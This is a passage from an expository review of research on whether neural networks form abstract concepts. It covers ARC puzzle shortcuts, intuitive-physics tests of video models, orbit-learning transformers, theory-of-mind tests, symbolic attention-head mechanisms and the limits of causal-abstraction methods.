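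The mismatch between the models' answers and their own programs is harder to explain away. When a model had written a correct program for a puzzle but failed another test on it, the failed answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. The model had stated the right rule but acted on something else in a separate conversation. People also make mistakes with rules they know, but they can usually refer back to a rule they have just written out. The models had to find the rule again for each test, so the result shows more about whether they reach the same rule every time than about whether they can follow one.

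### Does a non-human route count against a model?

Any set of demonstrations fits more than one rule. The intended rule is the one that seems simplest to people, who see colours and shapes. A model may instead get the puzzle as a table of numbers, where nothing shows that 2 being larger than 1 is irrelevant. People wouldn't use the order of the numbers, but it isn't irrational for the model to do so.

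A rule that relies on irrelevant details can fail when those details change. If someone swapped the numbers for red and blue throughout a puzzle, a rule about top and bottom objects would still work, but a rule about the order of the numbers might not. That risk is a good reason to count the number rule as a shortcut, but the fact that a person wouldn't have thought of it is not.

In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini proposed turning a magenta cell black if it touched a black area connected to the border of the grid. Beger and colleagues classed this rule as unintended, and the graders treated connection to the border as a stand-in for the concept of containment. But the colouring method also relies on connection to the border, and it gives the right answer for any closed curve. The weakness of Gemini's rule is that it applies to single cells, so it would leave the middle of a solid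 magenta square untouched, because all the neighbours of that cell are magenta. Someone who thinks in objects would remove the whole square or none of it. A version of the rule that applied to whole objects would not have this fault, though it would be just as unlike human thinking.

Programs give further evidence that unfamiliar reasoning can produce general rules. In the *PotARCin* experiments, researchers ran the programs that GPT-5.4 had written for 20 puzzles on up to 10,000 additional examples each. Every program that had passed at first also passed on these examples.

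ARC-AGI-3 is also harder to pass with a shortcut than a single grid, because a rule that happens to fit the first level of a game is likely to fail on a later one. Astra finished nearly all the levels with fewer actions than a typical person. The detailed evidence of shortcuts comes from older or smaller models, often with limited reasoning, so it cannot show that Astra relies on shortcuts too.

Whether a network solves puzzles the way people do matters more for explaining its abstractions. People can predict what a system will do in a new case if it uses their concept of an object or writes down a rule they can follow. The adapter that raised Astra's score to 99.9% works by preserving reasoning that outsiders cannot read. The notes from the standard setup are easier to inspect, but Astra played worse when it had only those notes.

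## Do networks grasp everyday objects, causes and people?

Solving ARC puzzles takes little knowledge of the world, but much of common sense is such knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader apparently has to know that a large thing doesn't fit inside a smaller one. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar pair in 1972.

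Guessing scores 50% on this test, and the best entry in a 2016 competition scored 58%. By 2019, a language model with extra training on similar problems scored about 90%. Few researchers concluded that machines had acquired common sense. Some of the sentences had been online for years, and some contained giveaways. In "The racecar zoomed past the school bus because it was going so fast", a program can tell what "it" refers to just by having learned that "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The test rested on the assumption that only common sense could produce the right answers. Later tests of everyday physics are meant to measure what a network predicts will happen, without relying on words.

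### Surprise as a measurement

In the violation-of-expectation method, psychologists show infants two nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen drops, the ball is either there or gone. Infants who look longer at the impossible scene presumably expected the ball to persist.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied it to V-JEPA, a video network from Meta. V-JEPA has an encoder $f$, which turns video into activations, and a predictor $p$. During training, the researchers hide part of each video, and the predictor learns to fill in the encoder's representation of the hidden part. It doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the flicker of leaves. "Surprise" is the size of the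 prediction error:

$$S = \lVert p(f(\text{earlier frames})) - f(\text{later frames}) \rVert_1.$$

The network passes a pair of videos if $S$ is higher for the impossible one. V-JEPA passed 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks. Untrained copies passed about 50%, and a network that predicts pixels did only slightly better. V-JEPA also equalled or beat people on every property in IntPhys. Even a version trained on 128 hours of different videos passed more than 70% of pairs. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can learn intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. But on solidity and collisions, which involve two objects, they found no clear improvement over untrained networks.

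The result did not carry over well to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used realistic settings, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Its videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball either rolls straight on or changes course, with or without a brick in its way. Each path is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a network can't score well by favouring one kind of motion. V-JEPA scored 54%, and its successor V-JEPA 2 was the best model at 57.5%. People scored 96%. The human score is based on the majority vote of three people, which raises it a little, but the models' scores are also the best of several runs.

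The original 98% now looks less impressive too. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) rebuilt IntPhys to remove a shortcut in how the scenes had been rendered. The best models they tested, including V-JEPA 2, scored about 71% on the rebuilt version.

Results on IntPhys 2 in 2026 depended heavily on the method. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on the activations of video generators and encoders, and all the models scored roughly 55% to 68%. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78% for V-JEPA 2 with a probe that can weigh different moments of a video, while two simpler probes on the same model did much worse. Shuffling the frames lowered the 78% score by about 24 points, so it depended partly on the order of events. Probes learn from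 labelled examples, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores based on surprise. *PhysMRV* (2026) gave four open-weight vision-language models written descriptions of the events and relevant physical rules, but their scores stayed between 48% and 54%.

### What the prediction error responds to

A high prediction error may have nothing to do with physics. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and falling further is possible only through the gap. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings. Using higher error to identify the impossible event would therefore give the right answer for the gap and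 the wrong one for the platform, apparently because stopping was harder for the model to predict whatever the cause.

When Hristov and colleagues used a fixed error threshold to label single videos, it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones as impossible. A linear probe on V-JEPA 2's activations still correctly classified events in IntPhys 2 as possible or impossible about 58% of the time, so the activations contain some physical information that the error score does not reliably reflect.

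The error may also come from the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible. They tested a V-JEPA model partway through its training on videos from cameras worn by young children. By the usual score, which averages over the whole picture, the model passed 66 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those 66, the error at the violation gave the wrong answer. By the end of training, the two scores agreed much more often, on about 89% of pairs, though they can agree on a wrong answer.

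In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) directly examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts for an object that has just disappeared from view. They hid a moving ball and compared the model's prediction for the hidden area with two versions of the scene, one with the ball still there and one without it. At first the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes, but about a quarter of a second later this had fallen to 0%. Even then, a weak trace of the ball remained in the prediction.

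They also tested containment by closing a box over a ball and later opening it. A probe could still identify what was in the box from the encoder's activations 3.5 seconds after it closed. But when the same probe read the predictor's output, it found the ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second. As with the engineering sketches, one part of the network contained information that another part needed but did not use.

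The model can sometimes avoid this failure, and extra training can correct it. When Xie and Alanwar hid most of the surroundings as well, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, one of the three model sizes kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. After brief extra training on simulated containers, the predictor predicted the ball in the opened box in 100% of scenes, up from 5%. The model's score on the IntPhys benchmark also rose, from 84% to 93%. But extra training without containers raised that score too, so a higher score is poor evidence that a network has learned that things stay inside boxes.

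### Three cups and a ball

The physics tests so far mostly used networks much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested one of those leading models, Gemini-4 Argon, on three tasks in which it first had to learn what unfamiliar sounds meant. In the hardest task, a video shows three cups being swapped, one of which hides a ball, and each kind of swap has its own sound. The picture then disappears, and only the sounds indicate the next three or four swaps. The model has to choose which of two endings is right.

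| Task | What the solver has to do | Gemini-4 Argon | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Match tones to coloured lights | 66.1% | 90.3% |
| Random Walk | Add up hops to the left and right | 60.9% | 84.7% |
| 3-Cups | Follow swaps in order | 50.8% | 84.4% |

Guessing gives 50% on each task. Counting is enough for Random Walk, and Argon's score rose to 75.7% when the prompt hinted at this. Counting can't solve 3-Cups, because the order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts on the left, swapping left with middle and then middle with right moves it to the right. In the opposite order, the first swap doesn't move the ball and the second moves it to the middle.

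This result may mean that Argon can't simulate a sequence of physical events. But Argon may instead have misidentified the sounds, which its modest score on Random Walk makes plausible. Getting even one swap wrong could lead to a wrong answer, even if Argon reasoned perfectly about the cups. Describing the swaps in words would separate the two explanations. The study also left out models that cannot take video and sound files directly, so its results don't cover several of Argon's main competitors.

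Argon did relatively well when it could use prior knowledge of familiar objects. It matched materials to their sounds 79% of the time in real recordings but only 58.5% of the time in synthetic pairs that differed in nothing else. People scored above 93% on both. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that models identify an object and rely on how such objects usually sound. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that vision-language models asked for numerical answers about motion rely more on previously learned facts than on the video.

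### Orbits and the law of gravity

A network can make excellent predictions without learning the cause behind them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained on orbits learns anything like Newton's force.

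Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then retrained it to output the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. A network that already based its predictions on forces should need few examples to do this, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

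Next, Vafa and colleagues retrained the network on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its answers. The correct formula is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

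Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why this happens. The researchers took networks that had learned to predict moves and retrained them to reconstruct the board. The networks often got pieces wrong, but their boards still implied the correct set of legal next moves. Their original training had rewarded them only for distinctions that affected the next move. Similarly, a network trained to predict orbits doesn't have to represent a force if it can continue the curve without one.

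The comparison in the formula test may be unfair, though, because the comparison model received the masses and the network received only positions. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet is also harder to move by the same factor, so its mass barely affects its orbit. The network therefore has little chance of working out the planet's mass from positions, and it needs the mass to calculate the force. This may explain some of the strange formulas, but it explains the errors in our own solar system less well, because the network had examples of the forces there.

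Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with an unrelated random vector, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It did so only roughly, and a network without accurate distances cannot calculate $1/r^2$. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up, their networks learned to fit ellipses.

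To get from ellipses to forces, Liu and colleagues restricted how much of the past the network could see. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} - \frac{GM\,\Delta t^2}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_i\rVert^3}\,\mathbf{r}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the planet's position relative to the sun at step $i$, $M$ is the sun's mass and $G$ is the gravitational constant. The next position depends only on the last two, as long as the sun's mass is the same throughout, as it was in their simulations. A network with a long history could fit an ellipse to it. With only the most recent positions, it had too little of the curve to fit and developed representations of the force instead.

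So an ordinary transformer can learn the more general abstraction, but good prediction alone was not enough for it to do so. The researchers chose the restriction because they already knew what kind of law they were looking for. A language model trained on physics textbooks can output Newton's law, but that doesn't show it could have found the law from data on orbits.

### Beliefs and goals

People also explain events by what someone wants and believes. In a classic test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a child must combine Sally's goal (getting the marble) with her false belief about where it is. Such stories are common in psychology textbooks, so a language model could answer by recalling them.

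Michal Kosinski's 2024 study *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* tested models on 40 newly written problems. Each had a story about a person with a false belief and three close variants in which the belief was true, for example because the person had looked inside the container. It also had versions of all four with the contents or places reversed. A model had to get all eight right to solve a problem, so always giving the false-belief answer would fail. GPT-4 solved 75% of the problems, about as many as six-year-olds did.

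The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 why such variants matter. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that someone who read the label would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that the person would expect chocolate, although anyone could see the popcorn.

A model can also recognise what someone believes without being able to predict what they will do. *SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, tested models on stories such as one in which a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps without knowing that they are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that the people in these stories were unaware of the problem, but it predicted their behaviour correctly only about half the time. An early reasoning model did much better. A model that doesn't use beliefs to predict actions lacks a central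 part of the everyday concept of belief, even if it answers questions about beliefs well. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results are useful as a guide to testing for the concept, but they aren't evidence of what models in late 2026 lack.

### Sentences, simulations and skills

These tests reflect different ideas of what common sense is. For much of the twentieth century, AI researchers thought of it as a huge collection of sentences, such as "large things do not fit in small containers". A second view is that people run approximate simulations. Xu and Cai trace an influential version of this view to 2013 work by Peter Battaglia and colleagues, who proposed that people predict physical events with something like a video game's physics engine. The cups task fits this view because the natural way to solve it is to imagine each swap.

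Browning, in *Making Common Sense*, defends a third view, which builds on the philosopher John Haugeland's distinction between three kinds of representation. Logical representations, such as sentences, state separate facts. Iconic ones, such as maps and photographs, show how things are arranged. Distributed ones, such as those in neural networks, encode a skill by linking patterns in a situation to suitable responses. A table-tennis player reads the spin on a ball and returns it in one act, without consulting a sentence or a picture. Browning argues that "doing precedes knowing" and that common sense is a bundle of such skills.

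This fits much of the evidence on video networks. V-JEPA 2 learned to fill in hidden areas, mostly from what was visible around them, and it was poor at remembering what had gone into a box until researchers trained it on boxes. Browning accepts that skills of this kind have "tunnel vision", since a network may treat a rare event as a more familiar one. But people can follow a ball under three cups without having practised with those cups or sounds. A skill that covers only familiar cases is hard to distinguish from a shortcut. The skill view therefore still needs an explanation of how skills combine in new situations, which is easier to explain on the other two views. A network could also learn to simulate as one of its skills, so the second and third views are compatible.

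### Does common sense need a body?

Browning thinks that what a creature represents depends on its body, its senses and what it needs to do. A stronger claim is that a system cannot learn everyday physics without acting on things. Infants push, drop and squeeze objects, whereas V-JEPA learns only from video. Garrido and colleagues suggest this might be why it did badly on collisions, though they also say collisions may be rare in its training videos. The general worry is in the title of a 2025 opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*.

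More training video does not seem to be enough for current video generators to reason as well as people. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) trained one on up to a million clips of reasoning tasks, some of them about intuitive physics. The generator's performance improved, then levelled off well below that of people. Its design could be the limit, and adding a body would not necessarily fix that.

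Some results count against the stronger claim. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) gives examples in which a video model predicts the effects of weight, which seems like something one has to feel. The model predicts that a light object will be pushed along when a heavy one moves into it, but that a heavy object will stay put when a light one moves into it. These are a few illustrations, not a rigorous test. The training on simulated containers is stronger evidence, since V-JEPA 2 learned to predict that the ball would be in the box without handling either.

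Networks that are given information about actions can use it to predict what happens next. Hristov and colleagues tested three models that predict the result of an action, including LeWorldModel, and all three made larger errors when given the wrong action. *LeWorldModel* (2026) also reports higher surprise when an object jumps to a random place. But all three models also made larger errors when colours changed, even though the physical events stayed the same. A fairer test of the embodiment argument would be to train two copies of a network on the same videos, give only one of them a record of the actions, and compare them on collisions and containment.

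## What inside a network carries an abstract relation?

Researchers also trace simple relations through a network's activations, because a puzzle score can't show whether the network uses a relation or something that merely accompanies it. One of the simplest relations is a match between the first and third items of a sequence. Someone who has seen "cup, fog, cup" and "tree, shoe, tree" will complete "lamp, sand" with "lamp". This rule is called ABA, where A and B are variables that any word can fill. In "cup, fog, fog" the second and third words match, so the rule is ABB. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues used such rules to argue that human minds process symbols.

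In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) searched language models for the parts that follow these rules. They built the sequences from random tokens such as "iac" and "ilege", so knowing which words usually occur together would not help. After two examples, the open-weight model Llama-3.1 70B completed 95% of the sequences correctly.

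### Three stages for one rule

A language model computes a vector of activations for each token and updates it layer by layer. Information moves between tokens through attention heads, of which Llama-3.1 70B has 64 in each of its 80 layers. At position $i$, a head outputs a weighted average over the current and earlier positions,

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j,$$

where the weight $a_{ij}$ is large if a "query" vector at position $i$ matches a "key" vector at position $j$, and the "value" $\mathbf{v}_j$ is what the head copies. A head can therefore select a position by one property and copy a different one.

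According to Yang and colleagues, the model completes "lamp, sand" in three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* turn words into variables. At the third word of "cup, fog, cup", they give most weight to the earlier "cup", because it matches. They mainly copy its place in the example and not its identity. The third word thus acquires a tag that amounts to "same as the first", which serves as the variable A. The third word of "tree, shoe, tree" acquires the same tag.
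2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern. At the end of the prompt, they give most weight to the third word of each example, where the tag is A, and predict that A comes next.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* turn the variable back into a word. They select the word that fills the role of A in the unfinished sequence and copy it, which gives "lamp".

The main evidence comes from swapping activations between two prompts. Suppose one prompt follows the rule ABA, with the example "cup, fog, cup" followed by "lamp, sand", and the other follows ABB, with "fog, cup, cup" followed by "sand, lamp". In both prompts, the third word of the example is "cup" and the right answer is "lamp". The researchers copied a head's output at that third word from the ABB run into the ABA run. If the output encodes only the word "cup", the answer should stay "lamp". If it encodes the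 variable (A or B), the model should apply ABB to "lamp, sand" and answer "sand", which is wrong for both original prompts.

Swaps of this kind at the third word in early layers, and at the end of the prompt in middle layers, shifted the model towards the predicted answer. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and exchanged the last two words, which had an effect in late layers. Switching off the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers switched off heads with small effects from the same layers, they had to switch off almost every head in the model to do as much damage.

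The outputs of the first two groups of heads also carry some information about the particular word, so the variables are not perfectly abstract. But a probe trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of each output encodes the rule regardless of the words.

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. All the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models solved the task and had all three kinds of head. The older GPT-2 models did badly and showed little sign of symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared when the models continued letter strings and completed analogies based on synonyms and antonyms, but partly in different heads, so a model seems to reuse the strategy more than the heads themselves.

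Yang and colleagues think the result partly supports both sides of the dispute over connectionism, because networks can apparently develop symbols without having them built in but may need symbols of some kind to reason abstractly. The evidence for ABA is strong, since the researchers predicted wrong answers and then made the network give them. The evidence is weaker for reasoning in general, because the rules have only two variables and take one step to apply.

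### When the mechanism appears

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. To test for a variable, they averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA examples ($\hat{\mathbf{e}}_A$) and over many ABB examples ($\hat{\mathbf{e}}_B$). They then changed the activations $\mathbf{z}$ for a new ABA example to

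$$\mathbf{z} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}_A + \hat{\mathbf{e}}_B.$$

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the network switches to the answer that the other rule would give.

The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. When the networks first became accurate, it was only 5% with a vocabulary of 100 words and close to 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate for the 100-word vocabulary to 95%.

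Li and Webb also gave the networks a possible shortcut. In the extreme case, half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a network could identify the rule from the third word without comparing it to any other. The networks still scored almost perfectly on new sequences of this kind, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. When the researchers reversed the roles of the words, networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed, while those with much larger vocabularies succeeded however strong the bias had been. Some networks with small vocabularies also switched to the variable if training continued long after their accuracy had levelled off, though the switch was not visible in their accuracy.

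The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb used the same design as the smallest GPT-2 model, so that design does not prevent a network from learning symbol abstraction heads. Even a plain multilayer network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps. This doesn't show that it works the same way, because with only two rules to tell apart, a high flip rate means that one direction in the activations determines which rule the network applies. A network could have such a direction without anything like a variable that refers to a word. The networks with attention developed only the first of the three stages and applied the rule by a different method. Li and Webb suspect that the other two stages need a greater variety of rules.

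### One vector for a relation

Research on function vectors had already suggested that a model can pack a relation into a single vector. In 2023, groups led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd studied prompts that show a task through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". Todd's group scrambled the examples ("house → cold, eagle → small") so that they no longer showed the task. They then inserted each head's average output from intact prompts, one head at a time, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_h$ of the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads that helped most:

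$$\mathbf{FV} = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{\mathbf{a}}_h.$$

If researchers add the vector for opposites while a model reads "fast:", with no examples, the model tends to answer "slow".

Yang and colleagues found that the heads that produce function vectors are largely the symbolic induction heads they had identified. Across the heads of Llama-3.1 70B, scores for the two roles correlated at 0.86. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel tracked the three stages as the number of examples grew. The mechanism was already working before the models became accurate, and each head's contribution grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Injecting a function vector without any examples raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

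*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) found that the function vector for "opposite" was not the same across English, French and multiple-choice questions, so it encodes more than the relation. In the Llama models, function vectors from multiple-choice questions about opposites were more similar to those from multiple-choice questions about categories than to those from ordinary questions about opposites. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extended the test to seven relations and four models, and found that the multiple-choice and ordinary function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular.

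They therefore measured instead how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, and chose the heads whose outputs were most alike when two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format. The sum of these heads' outputs is a "concept vector". In each of the four models, the five best heads for concept vectors and the five best for function vectors did not overlap.

To compare the vectors, the researchers mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, which usually made the models translate the next word. They then added a vector for "opposite" taken from one of three formats. The table shows which continuation of "salty" gained the most probability in Llama-3.1 70B, and the gain in percentage points.

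| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French | "su", presumably from "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions made the model produce the bracket that begins an answer such as "(a)", so it had carried the format along with the relation. With the concept vector, the model answered "sweet" every time. But concept vectors could hardly introduce a relation that wasn't already in the prompt, though they could strengthen one that was. In the 2025 experiments, when the prompt had no examples, they produced the right answer 2% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 58% for function vectors.

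Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept heads may recognise the relation while the function heads carry it out. Alternatively, the concept heads may be a backup that plays little part in ordinary answers, in which case the model's most abstract representation of "opposite" would not be what usually produces its answers. Either way, the results limit what the three-stage mechanism shows. The variables in ABA stay the same when the words change, but the heads that continue the pattern overlap with heads whose output depends heavily on format.

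In the 2025 experiments, the researchers did not find even a concept vector for two relations, "previous" and "next". They looked for heads that encode each relation in the same way for weekdays, letters and positions in a row of symbols, and scored each head from its similarity pattern. No head scored above 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the best head on relations such as "opposite". The larger Llama model still answered 98% of questions about familiar lists correctly, and 62% of those about rows of symbols. It may store "next" separately for each kind of list, which would help explain why reordered alphabets cause trouble. But, as with the ARC puzzles that Mondorf and colleagues studied, failing to find a cluster doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept.

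### The swap test

Swapping activations between two inputs, which researchers call an interchange intervention, can also test an explanation of a whole computation. A simpler computation is a causal abstraction of the network if it meets the standard of faithfulness described earlier, which is that matching changes to the two have matching effects.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it first adds the first two and stores the result. We run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6. In the second run, the stored result should be 9. We copy the activations that supposedly hold it into the first run, where the last number is still 3. If the explanation is right, the network must answer

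$$(4 + 5) + 3 = 12.$$

An answer of 15 would suggest that the activations hold the complete total, and an answer of 9 would suggest that they hold only the first number ($4 + 2 + 3$). An answer of 12 would fit two explanations, because the activations could hold the sum of the first two numbers, giving $(4 + 5) + 3$, or the sum of the last two, giving $1 + (5 + 6)$. If the activations came from 4 + 5 + 9 instead, the first explanation would give 12 and the second 15. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report how often the network gives the predicted answer.

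Deciding which activations to swap is harder in a trained network than in one built by hand. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned much the same task as their hand-built one, comparing two pairs of objects. No group of units corresponded to "the first two objects match". When the researchers rotated the space of activations, so that each new axis mixed several units, they found the variable, and swaps along the new axes had the predicted effects. (Sparse autoencoders also look for directions that mix many units, but without a hypothesis about what they will find.)

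### Maps that fit anything

A rotation is a simple map from activations to variables, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any map is allowed, practically any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

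For example, suppose the adding network never calculates the sum of the first two numbers, but its activations differ for every input. A flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations as 4, 5 and 6, then add 4 and 5 itself to get 9. After the swap, the map has to turn "9" and "3" back into activations, and it can produce any activations that make the network output 12. The network then passes every test even though the map did the arithmetic.

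Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible map, language models with random weights passed 100% of the swap tests, though they couldn't do the task at all. In a small network that judged pairs of objects, the relevant variables seemed harder to find in the last layer when the maps were rotations. This difference disappeared with flexible maps.

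Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on an extreme form of overfitting. It shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This limitation applies more to the theorem than to the experiments, where the researchers tested the maps on examples not used in training. Even flexible maps did not fit every algorithm, however. In the small network, no map scored above about 50% for an algorithm that just stored the first object, probably because the maps were still not powerful enough.

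A better defence is to use only simple maps. In a language model with 410 million parameters, a complicated map fitted the algorithm at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything. Rotations, which are simple maps, came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained. A good fit from a simple map is therefore evidence about the network, particularly if the same map fails on an untrained copy. However, researchers who use only simple maps will miss variables that a network encodes in a more complicated way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that required a non-linear map, but researchers have found one in small networks trained to repeat sequences.

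Simple maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps, slightly more flexible than rotations, can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. On some tasks, however, rotations alone recovered nothing meaningful, so researchers cannot always avoid the more flexible maps.

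The evidence for the three-stage mechanism largely avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues copied the raw outputs of attention heads from one run to another without training a map, so their results could not have come from computation in a map rather than in the model.

### The right picture from a disordered network

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that a network can produce perfect output even when its internals are badly organised. They used networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the variations they liked. Each picture comes from a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to reproduce three Picbreeder pictures, of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The copies looked almost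 identical to the originals.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight usually distorted several parts of the picture at once. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation "fractured" because it represents one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in separate pieces, and "entangled" because it mixes things that should vary independently. Someone who saw only the two pictures would have no reason to think that only one network had a concept of a mouth.

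This clearly shows that correct output doesn't imply orderly representations, but it is weak evidence about language models. Each trained network had to reproduce a single picture. Its training data included no skull with an open mouth, so training did not favor representing the mouth separately. Li and Webb's experiments suggest that varied data matter a great deal, since their networks developed a variable only when the data were varied enough. The Picbreeder networks were also produced differently, with people choosing each step and the network's structure able to grow. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same fault, but their evidence is indirect.

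In the experiments on larger models, function vectors look somewhat fractured, because the model represents "opposite" differently in a multiple-choice question and an ordinary one. The tags for A and B are much more orderly, since the same heads produce them for unrelated words. A single network can apparently have both kinds of organisation, so whether a representation is fractured or orderly has to be settled separately for each concept.

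### Abstract patterns in models and brains

*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* compared models with human brains on longer patterns of the same kind, such as ABCDDCBA. The 25 participants chose the missing icon in each row while the researchers recorded their eye movements and electrical brain activity. Eight open-weight models received the same sequences as words. The participants averaged about 83%, and the three largest models scored 75% to 82%.

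As in the comparisons between networks, the researchers looked at which items were similar to one another. For each of the 28 pairs of the eight abstract patterns, they measured how much the model's activations differed and how much the brain signal differed just after a person's eyes settled on an icon. They took each model's activations from the layer that best separated the patterns, usually one near the middle, and chose that layer without using the brain data. For brain signals recorded at the front of the head, the two sets of differences correlated at 0.61 on average. About 1% of random relabellings of the patterns would be expected to match this well. The correlation was 0.16 for signals recorded around the moment of answering and 0.02 for signals recorded at rest before each trial.

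The match between the activations and the brain signals could come from simpler differences between the patterns, such as how often neighbouring items are the same, rather than from a shared representation of the rule. The correlation was positive over every region of the head that the researchers examined, not just the front, where they expected to find activity related to abstract rules. All eight models showed some match with the brain signals, including models that solved few of the puzzles. Phi-4 got only 32% right, but it did worst on largely the same patterns as people did.

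## Can the concepts inside a network be found and named?

In the experiments on ABA patterns and opposites, researchers knew in advance which relation they were looking for. Finding out what other concepts a network has is harder. One way to start is to note which inputs activate each of its neurons (the individual units). This sometimes works. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes a neuron in an image network that detected cars partly by the wheels underneath them. But when Amodei's company, Anthropic, looked at language models, the vast majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

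### Three features in two dimensions

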